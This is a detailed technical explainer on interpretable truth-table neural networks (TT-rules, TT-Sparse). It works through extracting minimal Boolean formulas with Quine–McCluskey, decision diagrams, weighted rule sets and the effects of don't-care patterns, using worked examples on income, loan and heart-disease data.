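TT-rules has two versions of the final layer, which weights the rules. In the first, weights can be any real number, such as 0.37 or −2.1, and Benamira and colleagues limit overfitting with dropout, which switches off random inputs during training. In the sparse binary version, each rule adds a point, subtracts a point or has no effect, and a trainable on-off mask removes most of the rules. On Adult without shuffles, the layer had 200 inputs, but an average of seven rules remained.

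The choice between real-valued and sparse binary weights is mainly a trade-off between accuracy and the number of rules. In Benamira, Guérand and Peyrin (2023), *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making*, the breast-cancer and diabetes models used real-valued weights for better performance. The two models for gene data, whose datasets each had more than 20,000 columns, used sparse binary weights to reduce the number of rules. One of those two was a regression model, so binary weights can be used for numerical predictions, although the main TT-rules paper presents real-valued weights as the way to extend the method to regression.

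On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity loan applications, the real-valued version of TT-rules reached an accuracy of 0.733 with a complexity of 103,763, and the sparse binary version reached 0.727 with a complexity of 574. The final layer probably does not explain the whole difference in complexity, because it can remove rules but not shorten them, and the average rule shrank from about 129 conditions to 7. The smaller model must also have kept only unusually simple rules or used smaller filters.

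TT-Sparse always uses real-valued weights. Its final layer also receives the input features through a skip connection that bypasses the nodes. A feature that matters on its own, such as chest pain during exercise, can then have its own weight without taking up a node. In the printed heart-disease model, three of the five weighted terms are single features. Removing the skip connection lowered performance in Soegeng and colleagues' tests.

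They describe these terms as weighted thresholds, but their printed model for classifying iris flowers applies weights directly to measurements such as petal length, with no threshold. Those entries appear to be ordinary linear terms. Such terms are still exact, but a reader has to multiply a measurement by a weight instead of checking whether a condition holds.

### Limiting fan-in early or late

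A designer could also train a fully connected layer and remove connections until each node is small enough to enumerate. Soegeng's team compared TT-Sparse with three methods of this general kind, using the same node type and extraction procedure. The first, L₀ gating, gives each connection a trainable random gate and penalises open gates during training, but does not strictly limit fan-in. The second, L₁ pruning, penalises large weights during training, then removes the smallest until extraction is possible. The third also penalises large weights, but then keeps only the k largest weights in each node.

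The table gives the predictive score, then the complexity, counted in literals. The score is AUC for the first three datasets and R² for Abalone. The diabetes dataset is smaller than the hospital dataset above.

| Method | Heart | Diabetes | Yeast | Abalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT-Sparse | .931; 11 | .829; 7 | .826; 110 | .512; 61 |
| L₀ gates | .893; 55 | .757; 11 | .811; 123 | about 0; 1 |
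| L₁, then pruning | .902; 155 | .676; 17 | .798; 96 | .152; 3 |
| k largest weights | .904; 321 | .716; 20 | .812; 133 | .152; 4 |

TT-Sparse had the best score on every dataset. Its rules were not always the shortest, but the shorter rule sets on Abalone had almost no predictive power. With L₀ gates, only three of five diabetes runs produced nodes small enough to extract, and on Abalone only the strongest penalty produced such nodes. On Heart, the difference in complexity is more informative than the difference in AUC, because the test set contains only about 184 people and a gap of 0.03 could easily be partly due to chance.

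Soegeng and colleagues attribute the damage from late pruning to the way an unrestricted network spreads what it has learned over all the available connections. Consider a node with 20 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −10.5. It returns 1 when at least 11 of its inputs are 1. If pruning leaves four connections, the total can never exceed 4 − 10.5 = −6.5, so the node always returns 0. Retraining can correct the bias, but no function of four inputs can always tell whether at least 11 of the original 20 are 1, and the final layer was trained on the outputs of the old function. If the node is limited to four inputs from the start, training has to find a function that works with four inputs, and the rest of the network adapts to it.

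The third method ends with the same k inputs per node as TT-Sparse, but on Heart it needed 321 literals and still scored lower, so the final number of inputs does not fully explain the results. This may be partly because a weight's size is a poor guide to which columns a small node should use as inputs. Separate scores allow the network to change a node's inputs without using the same numbers to define its function.

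TT-Sparse also prunes after the main training, removing connections with small weights and retraining the rest while the selection of columns stays fixed. This is much less disruptive than pruning a fully connected layer down to a few inputs per node, because every node already has at most k inputs and the pruning only shortens an already small function.

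## From a trained filter to a truth table and a minimal formula

Once training has fixed a filter's weights, a program can run the filter on every possible patch and record the outputs. In their 2022 paper on TTnet, Benamira and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified filter, a single convolution followed by a step function. It covers a 2×2 patch of one black-and-white channel. The inputs are the patch's four values, read row by row as x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Their weights are 10, −1, 3 and −5, and the filter has no bias.

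### Filling in the table

For the pattern 0110, the total is −1 + 3 = 2, so the output is 1. The other fifteen patterns work the same way.

| Pattern | Total | Output | Pattern | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 10 | 1 |
| 0001 | −5 | 0 | 1001 | 5 | 1 |
| 0010 | 3 | 1 | 1010 | 13 | 1 |
| 0011 | −2 | 0 | 1011 | 8 | 1 |
| 0100 | −1 | 0 | 1100 | 9 | 1 |
| 0101 | −6 | 0 | 1101 | 4 | 1 |
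| 0110 | 2 | 1 | 1110 | 12 | 1 |
| 0111 | −3 | 0 | 1111 | 7 | 1 |

The paper gives −5, 3 and −2 as the totals for 0101, 0110 and 0111, apparently because it omits the −1 for x₁. The signs are the same either way, so the outputs are correct.

Ten patterns have output 1. Writing each as an AND of four literals and joining them with ORs would give a correct DNF with 40 literals.

### Merging rows

The standard way to shorten such a formula comes from the design of telephone exchanges and early computers, where a shorter formula required less equipment. The philosopher W. V. Quine published the basic method in 1952. In *Minimization of Boolean Functions*, McCluskey (1956) turned it into a procedure that a computer could follow.

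McCluskey's method relies on merging pairs of patterns that have output 1 and differ in a single bit. The output is 1 whichever value that bit takes, so one pattern with a dash in that position can replace both. For example, 0010 and 0110 merge into 0-10, which stands for NOT x₀ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃. McCluskey sorts the patterns by their number of 1s, because two patterns that differ in one bit always belong to neighbouring groups.

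| Number of 1s | Patterns with output 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0010, 1000 |
| 2 | 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 |
| 3 | 1011, 1101, 1110 |
| 4 | 1111 |

The first round of merging produces fifteen patterns with one dash, and each of the ten original patterns is part of at least one. In the second round, patterns can merge only if their dashes are in the same place, which leaves seven patterns with two dashes: --10, 10--, 11--, 1-0-, 1-1-, 1--0 and 1--1. In the third round, 10-- and 11-- merge into 1---, and the other four patterns that start with 1 also merge in pairs into 1---. The pattern --10 can't merge because it would need --00 or --11, but 0000 and 0011 both have output 0.

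The patterns that never merge into a larger one are the prime implicants. Removing any literal from a prime implicant would make it true for some input pattern whose output should be 0. This filter has two prime implicants, 1--- (x₀) and --10 (x₂ AND NOT x₃).

The last step is to choose a cover, meaning a set of prime implicants that together account for every pattern with output 1.

| Prime implicant | 0010, 0110 | 1010, 1110 | The other six patterns starting with 1 |
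|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | no | yes | yes |
| x₂ AND NOT x₃ | yes | yes | no |

Only the second term covers 0010, and only the first covers 1000, so the formula needs both:

x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃).

Simplification reduces the 40 literals to three and removes x₁. When x₀ is 1, the total is at least 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, whatever the other inputs are. When x₀ is 0, the total is positive only if x₂ is 1 and x₃ is 0, and it is still 2 after x₁ subtracts 1. x₁ therefore has no effect on the output, though someone reading the weights might suppose it has a small one.

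The same procedure gives the CNF if it starts from the six patterns with output 0. These merge into 0-0- and 0--1, so the output is 0 exactly when (NOT x₀ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₀ AND x₃) is true. Negating this formula swaps the ANDs and ORs and reverses each literal:

(x₀ OR x₂) AND (x₀ OR NOT x₃).

### When there is a choice of terms

McCluskey's first example is a function of three inputs that gives 1 unless all three are equal. The six input patterns that give 1 form a ring, 001, 011, 010, 110, 100, 101 and back to 001, in which neighbours differ by one bit. Each neighbouring pair merges into a term of two literals, and these six terms can't be merged further, so they are the prime implicants. Each pattern is covered by two of them, so none is essential. Taking every second term around the ring covers all six patterns with three terms. There are two ways to do this, so the function has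 two minimal formulas.

A program that drops redundant terms one at a time may miss both. If it first drops two terms from opposite sides of the ring, four remain, and it can't remove any of them without losing a pattern. The procedure in Soegeng and colleagues' appendix removes redundant terms this way, starting with the most complex, so in its plain form it does not guarantee the shortest result.

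This matters less for TT-Sparse than for TTnet, because a filter with a single weighted sum leaves no choice between prime implicants. Each input can push the total in only one direction, so its variable appears either always plain or always negated. For any prime implicant, there is a pattern in which its literals are true and every other literal that would raise the total is false. A second prime implicant that was true for this pattern could use only some of the first one's literals, so the first would contain an unnecessary literal and could not be prime. Every prime implicant therefore covers a pattern that no other covers, and the shortest formula is the OR of all of them. This is no longer guaranteed if the table has don't-care patterns, because the program can choose the outputs for those patterns.

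Which formula is shortest also depends on what one counts. McCluskey looks for the fewest terms and uses the number of literals only to break ties. He warns that the result does not always have the fewest literals overall. Papers on truth-table networks usually measure complexity in literals or logic gates, which can favour a different formula.

### A filter with two layers

The same method works on the two-layer filter introduced earlier, whose first-layer kernels are (10, −1, 3), (6, −5, 4), (4, 4, −3) and (4, 4, 3). Each kernel covers x₀x₁x₂ at the first position and x₁x₂x₃ at the second. After ReLU, the second convolution applies weights (−5, 0, 9, −5) to the four results at the first position and (−5, 4, 0, 0) to those at the second.

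The earlier calculation for 0001 gave −15 + 16 = 1, so the output is 1. For the input 0011, the first position covers 001 and contributes −15 − 15 = −30. The second covers 011. Its sums after ReLU are 2, 0, 1 and 7, and it contributes −10. The total is −40, so the output is 0.

Each position can see only eight three-bit patterns, so a short table is enough to work out all sixteen totals.

| Bits seen | Sums after ReLU | Contribution at first position | Contribution at second position |
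|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 3, 4, 0, 3 | −30 | 1 |
| 010 | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 011 | 2, 0, 1, 7 | −36 | −10 |
| 100 | 10, 6, 4, 4 | −34 | −26 |
| 101 | 13, 10, 1, 7 | −91 | −25 |
| 110 | 9, 1, 8, 8 | −13 | −41 |
| 111 | 12, 5, 5, 11 | −70 | −40 |

The second position never adds more than 1, so the first must contribute 0 or 16 for the total to be positive. It contributes 16 only when it sees 010, but the second position then sees 100 or 101 and subtracts at least 25. The remaining possibility is 000 at the first position, and of the two inputs that begin this way, only 0001 has a positive total. With a single pattern there is nothing to merge, which confirms the formula given earlier:

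x₃ AND NOT x₀ AND NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂.

The formula is both a DNF with one term and a CNF with four single-literal clauses, so Benamira and colleagues can present it as a DNF in the TT-rules paper and as a CNF in their 2024 paper.

### Ties and rounding

In both filters, the input 0000 gives a total of exactly zero, as it does in every filter without biases. All-zero patches may be very common, for example in the black background of a handwritten digit. The step function printed in the TTnet papers, ½ + sgn(x)/2, returns one half at zero under the usual convention sgn(0) = 0, so it does not determine whether the truth table entry should be 0 or 1. Soegeng's team avoids the ambiguity by defining the output as 1 only if the total is greater than zero, both in the network and during extraction.

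If the extraction program returned 1 for a tie instead, both formulas would change. The first filter would gain the term NOT x₁ AND NOT x₃, so x₁ would appear to affect the output. In the second, 0000 and 0001 would merge into NOT x₀ AND NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂, and x₃ would drop out. Neither formula would give a reader reason to suspect an error.

Rounding can cause the same problem in filters with biases. Suppose a filter has weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a bias of −0.6, and all three inputs are 1. In double-precision arithmetic, adding the numbers in that order gives about 10⁻¹⁶, so the output is 1. Adding the weights in reverse order and then the bias gives exactly 0, so the output is 0. A GPU and a CPU may add numbers in different orders and store them at different precision.

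Rounding the weights themselves, which engineers often do to save memory, carries a larger risk. The two-layer filter outputs 1 for only one pattern, and its total for that pattern is only 1 above the threshold. Changing the last weight of its second kernel from 4 to 3.7 lowers the total to −15 + 14.8 = −0.2, and the filter then outputs 0 for every input. Any such compression therefore has to be done before extraction.

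The safest approach is to fill the table using the trained filter's own code at its original precision, and then treat the table as the model. Benamira and colleagues did something close to this in their 2024 paper. They trained the networks in PyTorch but ran the tests with the truth tables in NumPy, so their reported accuracies are those of the tables. They also cite work by Jia and Rinard showing that rounding errors can make some verifiers for real-valued networks unsound. Once a filter's table is complete, rounding can cause no further errors inside that filter, but it can still affect a final layer that adds up real-valued weights.

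### How many inputs are practical

Enumerating the truth table is trivial even for 16 inputs, but minimising the formula takes more work. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm guarantees the shortest formula for up to 12 inputs. Beyond that, Benamira and colleagues promise only a compact one.

Choosing the cover is the main difficulty. Udovenko's *DenseQMC* (2023) treats this step separately from finding the prime implicants. His program finds all the prime implicants of a 16-input function in about 0.01 seconds, using 5 MiB of memory. It takes 1.5 seconds for 20 inputs and 39 seconds for 23, which he gives as the limit for an ordinary laptop. Choosing the cover takes nearly all the time in a full minimisation. It is a set-cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Above 12 inputs, a program can choose a reasonably good cover heuristically, or skip the choice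 and take the OR of all prime implicants, which is always correct and, as Udovenko notes, can be compact enough.

Exact minimisation can go past the limit of 12 inputs, to 16 and beyond, when the filter is a single weighted sum without don't-care patterns. In that case, the OR of all prime implicants is already the shortest formula.

Udovenko also describes a common programming mistake. McCluskey's instructions, which suit work on paper, are to compare every pattern in one group with every pattern in the next. Many programs copy this, although a pattern has at most n possible partners and a program can look each of them up directly. The number of comparisons between all pairs can grow roughly as 6ⁿ, while the direct method needs about n × 3ⁿ steps. Soegeng's printed procedure also compares all the pairs, but with at most six inputs per node the extra time is negligible.

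The TT-rules team reports that extracting rules from a whole model takes 7 to 17 seconds for the Adult income data, 7 to 22 for Compas and 20 to 70 for the hospital diabetes data, including the steps that shorten the rules. This is fast enough for practical use, so the main constraint is the length of the formulas.

### How long the shortest formula can be

The worst case is parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Changing any one bit changes the output, so no two patterns with output 1 differ in just one bit, and no terms can be merged. The shortest DNF therefore has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms of n literals each, which is 8 terms for four inputs, 256 for nine and 32,768 for sixteen.

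No function of n inputs needs more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, because the 2ⁿ patterns form 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in the last bit, and one term is enough for each pair. Each term has at most n literals, so the formula needs at most n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ literals. Benamira and colleagues use this figure in the TT-rules paper as the average number of gates to expect per rule before don't-care patterns shorten it. It is a fair estimate for an unsimplified table in which half the outputs are 1, but after minimisation it is the maximum. For four inputs the figure is 32, while the two filters above need three and four literals.

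A single weighted sum cannot compute the parity of two or more inputs, and its formulas have a lower maximum size. Soegeng and colleagues cite a theorem that a node with k inputs has at most as many prime implicants as there are ways to choose half the inputs, rounding down if k is odd. They compared this limit with the nodes their networks learned, averaging over 28 datasets and five training runs. The figures below exclude the effect of don't-care patterns.

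| Inputs k | Most terms possible | Mean terms | Mean literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.59 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.33 | 5.57 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.63 | 10.51 |
| 6 | 20 | 5.65 | 19.24 |

They conclude that the nodes use only a fraction of their capacity, but the worst case is a lenient standard. Across all non-constant functions that a single weighted sum can compute, the shortest DNF averages 1.67 literals for two inputs, 3.12 for three and 6.06 for four. The learned nodes come within about 10 per cent of these averages, so up to four inputs they are hardly simpler than functions picked at random from the same family. The formulas are short mainly because k is small. The mean number of literals nearly doubles with each input beyond three, and at six inputs a single node takes some effort to read.

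A long DNF can also make a simple rule hard to recognize. "At least 8 of these 16 conditions" needs 12,870 terms and 102,960 literals. Quine–McCluskey finds the shortest DNF, but some functions have no short DNF. The procedure in the TT-Sparse paper can optionally use XOR, which shortens formulas for parity-like patterns, but the result is then no longer a DNF.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram computes the same function by testing one input at a time. For the first filter, the truth table has sixteen rows, but the diagram has only three tests. The diagram tests x₀ first, and if x₀ is 1, the output is 1. Otherwise it tests x₂, and if x₂ is 0, the output is 0. If x₂ is 1, it tests x₃, and the output is 1 only if x₃ is 0.

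Benamira and colleagues use the reduced ordered version. "Ordered" means that every path tests the variables in the same sequence. "Reduced" means that identical parts of the diagram are merged and that tests with no effect on the result, such as a test of x₁ here, are removed. Unlike in a decision tree, several branches can lead to the same later test. For a given order of variables, each function has exactly one such diagram, so two filters that compute the same function get the same diagram even if their weights differ.

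Merging branches makes parity easy to display. After each test, only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even matters, so each level after the first needs only two tests. Other functions are better written as formulas, or have diagrams whose size depends heavily on the order of the variables.

| Function of 16 inputs | Terms in shortest DNF | Tests in diagram |
|---|---|---|
| An odd number of 1s | 32,768 | 31 |
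| At least eight 1s | 12,870 | 72 |
| (x₀ AND x₁) OR (x₂ AND x₃) OR … OR (x₁₄ AND x₁₅) | 8 | 16 if each pair stays together; 510 if all the even-numbered inputs come first |

The two forms also suit different readers. A clerk checking one applicant can follow a single path through the diagram. An auditor who wants to know every way in which a rule can hold will find a DNF easier, because each term is one such way. In the TT-rules paper's diagrams for the Adult data, the first rule holds if a person has more than 11 years of education, investment gains above $4,200, or losses above $228. As a DNF, this rule has three terms of one literal each, so the formula and the diagram are equally short.

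## From formulas to a weighted set of rules

### One formula, several rules

A minimal formula refers to positions in a patch, such as x₀ and x₃, so replacing these positions with feature names gives a different rule for each patch the filter reads.

Benamira and colleagues illustrate this in their 2022 paper with the formula x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃) and six yes-or-no features. With a stride of 2, the filter reads two patches.

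| Variable | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | over 34 | went to university |
| x₁ | male | married |
| x₂ | went to university | born in the US |
| x₃ | married | born in France |

The first rule is "over 34, or university and not married". The second is "university, or born in the US and not born in France". Nobody is born in both countries, so "not born in France" is unnecessary, and a later step removes it. A university education satisfies the second rule by itself, but satisfies the first only for unmarried people. Marriage has no effect on the second rule because its formula does not contain x₁.

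Each filter produces one rule per position, so with L features, a fan-in of n and a stride of s, it produces ⌊(L − n)/s⌋ + 1 rules, the usual count for a convolution. Here that is ⌊(6 − 4)/2⌋ + 1 = 2. The TT-rules paper omits the + 1. In their example with five features, a fan-in of 4 and a stride of 1, Benamira and colleagues list two rules, but their formula gives one. They number the patches from 0, so their formula gives the index of the last patch rather than the count. The reported sizes of two of their networks match the corrected formula. On the Adult income data, ten filters with 20 positions each give the final layer 200 inputs, and on Compas, five filters with 12 positions each give it 60. The printed formula would give 190 and 55. The 295 inputs listed for the hospital diabetes network fit neither version.

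Rounding down the number of patches can leave some columns unread. The gene dataset has 23,689 columns, but its 2,961 patches of eight cover only 23,688, so no filter reads the last gene unless a shuffle moves it.

The rules from one filter have the same formula, but each has its own weight in the final layer. Training can therefore keep a filter's rule for one patch and discard its rule for another.

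### How the rules vote

To make a prediction, the program starts with a bias and adds the weight of each rule that holds. In a two-class problem, it predicts class 1 if the total is above zero and class 0 otherwise. Benamira and colleagues write this as two scores, one for the rules that favour class 1 and one for those that favour class 0, and compare them. Their equation has no bias, but a bias is equivalent to a rule that always holds.

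Suppose a lender uses the two rules above to predict whether an applicant earns more than $50,000 a year. The first rule has a weight of 1.2, the second has −0.7, and the bias is −0.3. One applicant is 29 and single, went to university, and was born in France. Both rules hold, so the total is −0.3 + 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.2, and the model predicts an income above $50,000. The sigmoid function σ converts this total into a probability of 0.55. If the applicant marries, the first rule no longer holds, so the total falls to −1.0 and the probability to 0.27.

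The six features have 64 possible patterns, but the model can give only four different answers.

| First rule | Second rule | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| yes | no | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| no | yes | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| yes | yes | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The weights do not directly show the effect of a single feature. For the 29-year-old before the marriage, a university education raises the total from −0.3 to 0.2. For a 40-year-old born in France, it lowers the total from 0.9 to 0.2, because age already satisfies the first rule. For a married 29-year-old born in the US, it does not change the total. To find the effect of a feature, a reader has to check every rule that contains it.

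In the sparse binary version of TT-rules, all the weights are +1 or −1, so a person can do the sum by counting. The breast-cancer model in Benamira and colleagues' healthcare paper works this way and has 24 rules. They print only two, enough to show what the rules look like but not to classify a patient.

Soegeng and colleagues print a complete TT-Sparse model for heart disease, with real-valued weights. ST depression and ST slope are measurements from an electrocardiogram.

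| Weight | Condition |
|---|---|
| −0.83 | non-anginal chest pain |
| 0.97 | angina during exercise |
| 1.13 | flat ST slope |
| 1.40 | (cholesterol below 167.63 AND ST depression at least 3) OR (not typical angina AND ST depression at least 3) OR (neither typical nor atypical angina AND cholesterol below 167.63) |
| −1.03 | (maximum heart rate at least 177.25 AND ST depression below 2.25) OR (atypical angina AND cholesterol below 224.88) |
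| −1.04 | always (the bias) |

A patient might have atypical angina, angina during exercise, a flat ST slope, cholesterol of 240, ST depression of 1.5 and a maximum heart rate of 130. The total is then −1.04 + 0.97 + 1.13 = 1.06, which gives a probability of heart disease of 0.74. If cholesterol were 220, the −1.03 rule would also hold, and the probability would drop to 0.51. The model has 14 literals, and Soegeng's team counts the bias as one more, for a complexity of 15.

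The same method works for regression, where the total is the prediction. With more than two classes, each rule has a separate weight for each class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. In the TT-Sparse model for iris flowers, for example, the rule "petal length at least 5.76 or petal width at least 1.87" adds 8.85 to one species' total and subtracts 10.55 from another's.

### Why this is not a rule list

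In a rule list, the program checks the rules in order, and the first one that holds decides the answer alone. Soegeng's team prints an example from Classy, a rule-list method by Proença and van Leeuwen, for data on whether blood donors give again:

1. If the donor has given at least 1,500 cc in total, first gave less than 59 months ago and last gave less than 7 months ago, the probability of another donation is 0.57.
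2. Otherwise, if the donor last gave less than 7 months ago, it is 0.29.
3. Otherwise, it is 0.11.

Every donor who meets the first condition also meets the second, but the second then has no effect. If the two rules were swapped, the longer one would never apply. In a weighted set, order makes no difference, but every rule that holds affects the answer. A rule list therefore gives a shorter explanation for one case, at least near the top of the list, because a reader needs to know only which rule applied and that the earlier ones did not. It also makes coarser predictions, since three entries allow only three probabilities, while five weighted conditions can produce up to 32.

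Benamira and colleagues classify their network as a rule set and cite Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) as showing that rule sets are easier to interpret than rule lists. But by their own description, all the rules in a rule set have the same weight. The sparse binary models come close, with weights of equal size but different signs. Models with real-valued weights do not, so the 2016 work is weak evidence that people would find those models easier to read than a rule list.

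### Estimating the size before training

Benamira and colleagues estimate the complexity of a TT-rules model in advance by multiplying n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ logic gates per rule by the number of positions and the number of filters. The table below compares this estimate, calculated with the corrected number of positions, with the averages they measured over five training splits. The measured models had no shuffled columns, and their rules had not yet been shortened.

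| | Adult: estimate | Adult: measured | Compas: estimate | Compas: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 200 | 7 | 60 | 13 |
| Conditions per rule | 80 | 5.6 | 192 | 27.1 |
| Total complexity | 16,000 | 47 | 11,520 | 343 |

The estimate is about 340 times too high for Adult and 34 times too high for Compas because it assumes that the final layer keeps every rule and that every formula has the maximum length. It is an upper limit rather than a forecast, but it helps a designer see how a change could affect the total. Adding a seventh input to each Compas filter would raise the limit per rule from 192 to 448, while halving the number of filters would halve the total.

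For a TT-Sparse node with six inputs, the limit is only 60 literals, and a rule such as "at least three of these six" reaches it.

Users cannot fix the final complexity in advance because it depends on what the network learns. A filter with six inputs may end up as a constant, a single literal or a formula with 192 literals, and training does not penalise long formulas. In the sparse binary version, training puts slight pressure on the mask that removes rules, but there is no target number of rules. The five Adult models varied considerably even with identical settings, averaging 7 rules with a spread of 2.2 and a complexity of 47 with a spread of 16.

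Some competing methods give the user more control over the complexity of the rules. In Soegeng and colleagues' experiments, RuleFit has a setting for the maximum number of rules, and GOSDT, a decision-tree method, has one for tree depth. TT-Sparse users can set the number of nodes and the inputs per node, but these settings only limit the complexity of the rules and do not determine it, so someone who needs a short rule set has to train several models and choose among them.

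### When filters read other filters

The general descriptions of TTnet and TT-rules include several layers of truth-table filters, but the tabular models have only one. In the TT-rules appendix, each network consists of an input layer that turns columns into bits, one layer of truth-table filters and the final weighted sum. The two convolutions in the Adult network are in the same layer. TT-Sparse also has one layer of nodes before its final layer. In all of these models, every literal is a named feature.

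In a deeper network, each literal in a second-layer formula stands for a whole first-layer formula. Suppose y₀ and y₁ are the two rules from the start of this section, and a second-layer filter has the formula y₀ AND NOT y₁. Written out in full, this becomes

(over 34 OR (university AND NOT married)) AND NOT (university OR (US AND NOT France)).

The second half requires that the person did not go to university, so "university AND NOT married" can never help, and marriage drops out. What remains is

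(over 34 AND NOT university AND NOT US) OR (over 34 AND NOT university AND France).

Two literals have become six, even after simplification. The growth can be much faster, because expanding an AND of several DNFs creates a term for every way of picking one term from each. If a filter computes the AND of eight first-layer outputs, each with three terms, the expansion has 3⁸ = 6,561 terms before any merge or cancel. Naming each first-layer formula and reusing the name avoids this growth, but readers then have to remember what each name means, and few such formulas correspond to a familiar concept.

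On images, each layer also enlarges the patch of pixels that a rule depends on. A kernel of width k widens the patch by (k − 1) times the product of all the earlier strides. The table gives the patch sizes for layers of 3×3 filters.

| Layers | Patch with stride 1 | Pixels | Patch with stride 2 | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3 | 9 | 3×3 | 9 |
| 2 | 5×5 | 25 | 7×7 | 49 |
| 3 | 7×7 | 49 | 15×15 | 225 |
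| 4 | 9×9 | 81 | 31×31 | 961 |

With a stride of 2, four layers are enough for a single rule to depend on an entire 28×28 digit.

The smallest of the digit-recognition networks that Benamira and colleagues built for robustness proofs has two layers of filters. Each first-layer filter takes nine pixels as input. Each second-layer filter takes eight bits, which come from two first-layer filters at four positions each. Each second-layer output is therefore a rule nested on top of first-layer rules, and it depends on a 6×6 patch of the image. The network has 48 second-layer filters with 16 positions each, which gives 768 nested rules. The final layer has a weight for each rule and each of the ten digits.

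Benamira and colleagues also propose a way to combine rules without a second layer of filters, by squaring weighted sums of the rules' outputs. Since each output yᵢ is 0 or 1, yᵢ² equals yᵢ, and yᵢyⱼ is the same as yᵢ AND yⱼ. The square is therefore another weighted set of rules:

(Σ wᵢyᵢ)² = Σ wᵢ²yᵢ + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼ (yᵢ AND yⱼ), with the last sum over all pairs i < j.

Pairing rules lets the model respond to combinations of features from different patches, but the 60 possible rules of the Compas network would add 1,770 pairs.

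### Why the whole network has no table

Enumerating the whole network would avoid nested formulas, but the truth table would have to cover every input feature at once. For Adult, 100 input bits give about 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns. Many are impossible, but far too many remain to enumerate. Compas has only 17 bits, which give 131,072 patterns, so a program could easily fill the table, although nobody could learn much by reading it.

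Another option is to compile the network into a circuit without listing every possible input. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020), Shi, Shih and colleagues do this for networks with binary inputs and step activation functions. They convert each neuron, and then the whole network, into a sentential decision diagram, which generalises the binary decision diagram and can branch on whole formulas instead of single variables. Their method can compile neurons with hundreds of inputs if the weights have limited precision, because the running total of weighted inputs can then take only a limited number of values, and the program can merge all partial inputs that give the same total.

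Shi's team used such circuits to explain and analyse networks that classify handwritten digits. A compiled circuit can be used to work out things that a list of weights does not reveal, such as how many inputs lead to a given answer. However, compiling the individual neurons does not guarantee a small circuit for the whole network, and even a compact circuit may be too complicated for a person to read. The researchers also acknowledge that SAT solvers scale better, since they only have to find one input with a given property and do not need a representation that can count all such inputs.

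## Shortening the rules, and what each step does to exactness

Quine–McCluskey gives the shortest formula for a complete truth table, so shortening a rule further means either leaving some outputs unspecified or changing the function. A program can simplify the rule set without changing any prediction by dropping rules whose weight is zero, moving the weight of an always-true rule into the bias, and merging identical rules by adding their weights. Some of the other methods produce rules that no longer match the trained network.

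### Patterns that cannot occur

One of the two income rules in the previous section, "university, or born in the US and not born in France", came from the formula x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃), where x₂ means born in the US and x₃ means born in France. Four of the table's sixteen patterns (0011, 0111, 1011 and 1111) describe someone born in both countries, which is impossible. The program therefore marks them as don't-care patterns, and the minimiser may give them whichever outputs make the formula shortest. If all four outputs are 1, every pattern with x₂ = 1 has output 1, and the rule shrinks to "university or born in the US".

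The filter's other rule keeps its original formula because its x₂ and x₃ stand for a university education and marriage, which can both be true of the same person. The program therefore has to minimise the formula separately for each patch, and rules from the same filter may end up with different formulas.

One-hot coding makes many input patterns impossible, because only one bit per categorical feature can be 1. With thermometer coding, a filter that reads the four bits "over 26", "over 34", "over 42" and "over 54" can receive only five of the sixteen patterns, and "over 26 AND over 34" always shortens to "over 34". In the TT-rules paper, Benamira and colleagues derive don't-care patterns automatically from the encoding or add them from background knowledge.

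The paper's example shortens the rule "born in the UK, not born in the US, no university, not married" by removing "not born in the US". The published list of outputs mistakenly puts the 1 in row 0010, which describes someone born in the US, while the filter's table has it in row 0001. Minimising the list as printed would give a rule about people born in the US.

After this step, the rules still match the network on every possible input, provided the excluded patterns are impossible. If both country bits come from a single "country of birth" column, the encoder cannot set both to 1. But if they come from separate tick-boxes, a clerk can tick both on a person's record by mistake. If that person has no university education, the network's filter returns 0 and the shortened rule returns 1.

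### Patterns absent from the training data

Soegeng and colleagues go further in TT-Sparse by recording which patterns each node receives from the training data and treating all others as don't-cares, even those that could occur later.

Suppose a node has six binary inputs describing a loan applicant: over 26, over 34, over 42, employed, owns a home, and no past default. Its weights are all 1 and its bias is −3.5, so it returns 1 when at least four of the six are true. Its truth table has 64 input patterns, but only 32 are possible because the three age bits can take only four combinations. Suppose also that every homeowner in the training data was employed and had no past default. Five combinations of the last three inputs remain, and if each occurs in all four age groups, the node receives 20 patterns in training.

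| Don't-care patterns | Terms | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 60 |
| The 32 impossible patterns | 7 | 19 |
| All 44 patterns absent from the training data | 4 | 9 |

The shortest formula in the last row is

(over 26 AND owns a home) OR (over 34 AND employed AND no past default) OR (over 42 AND employed) OR (over 42 AND no past default).

The formula gives the right output for all 20 observed patterns. Its term for homeowners does not mention jobs or defaults, because home ownership determined both in the training examples. For homeowners with any other combination of job and default status, the formula and the node have different age limits.

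| Homeowner | Node returns 1 if | Short rule returns 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| No job, past default | over 42 | over 26 |
| No job, no past default | over 34 | over 26 |
| Employed, past default | over 34 | over 26 |

The short rule and the node disagree on four of the twelve possible patterns that did not occur in training. For example, a 30-year-old homeowner with no job and a past default meets only two of the node's six conditions but satisfies the short rule.

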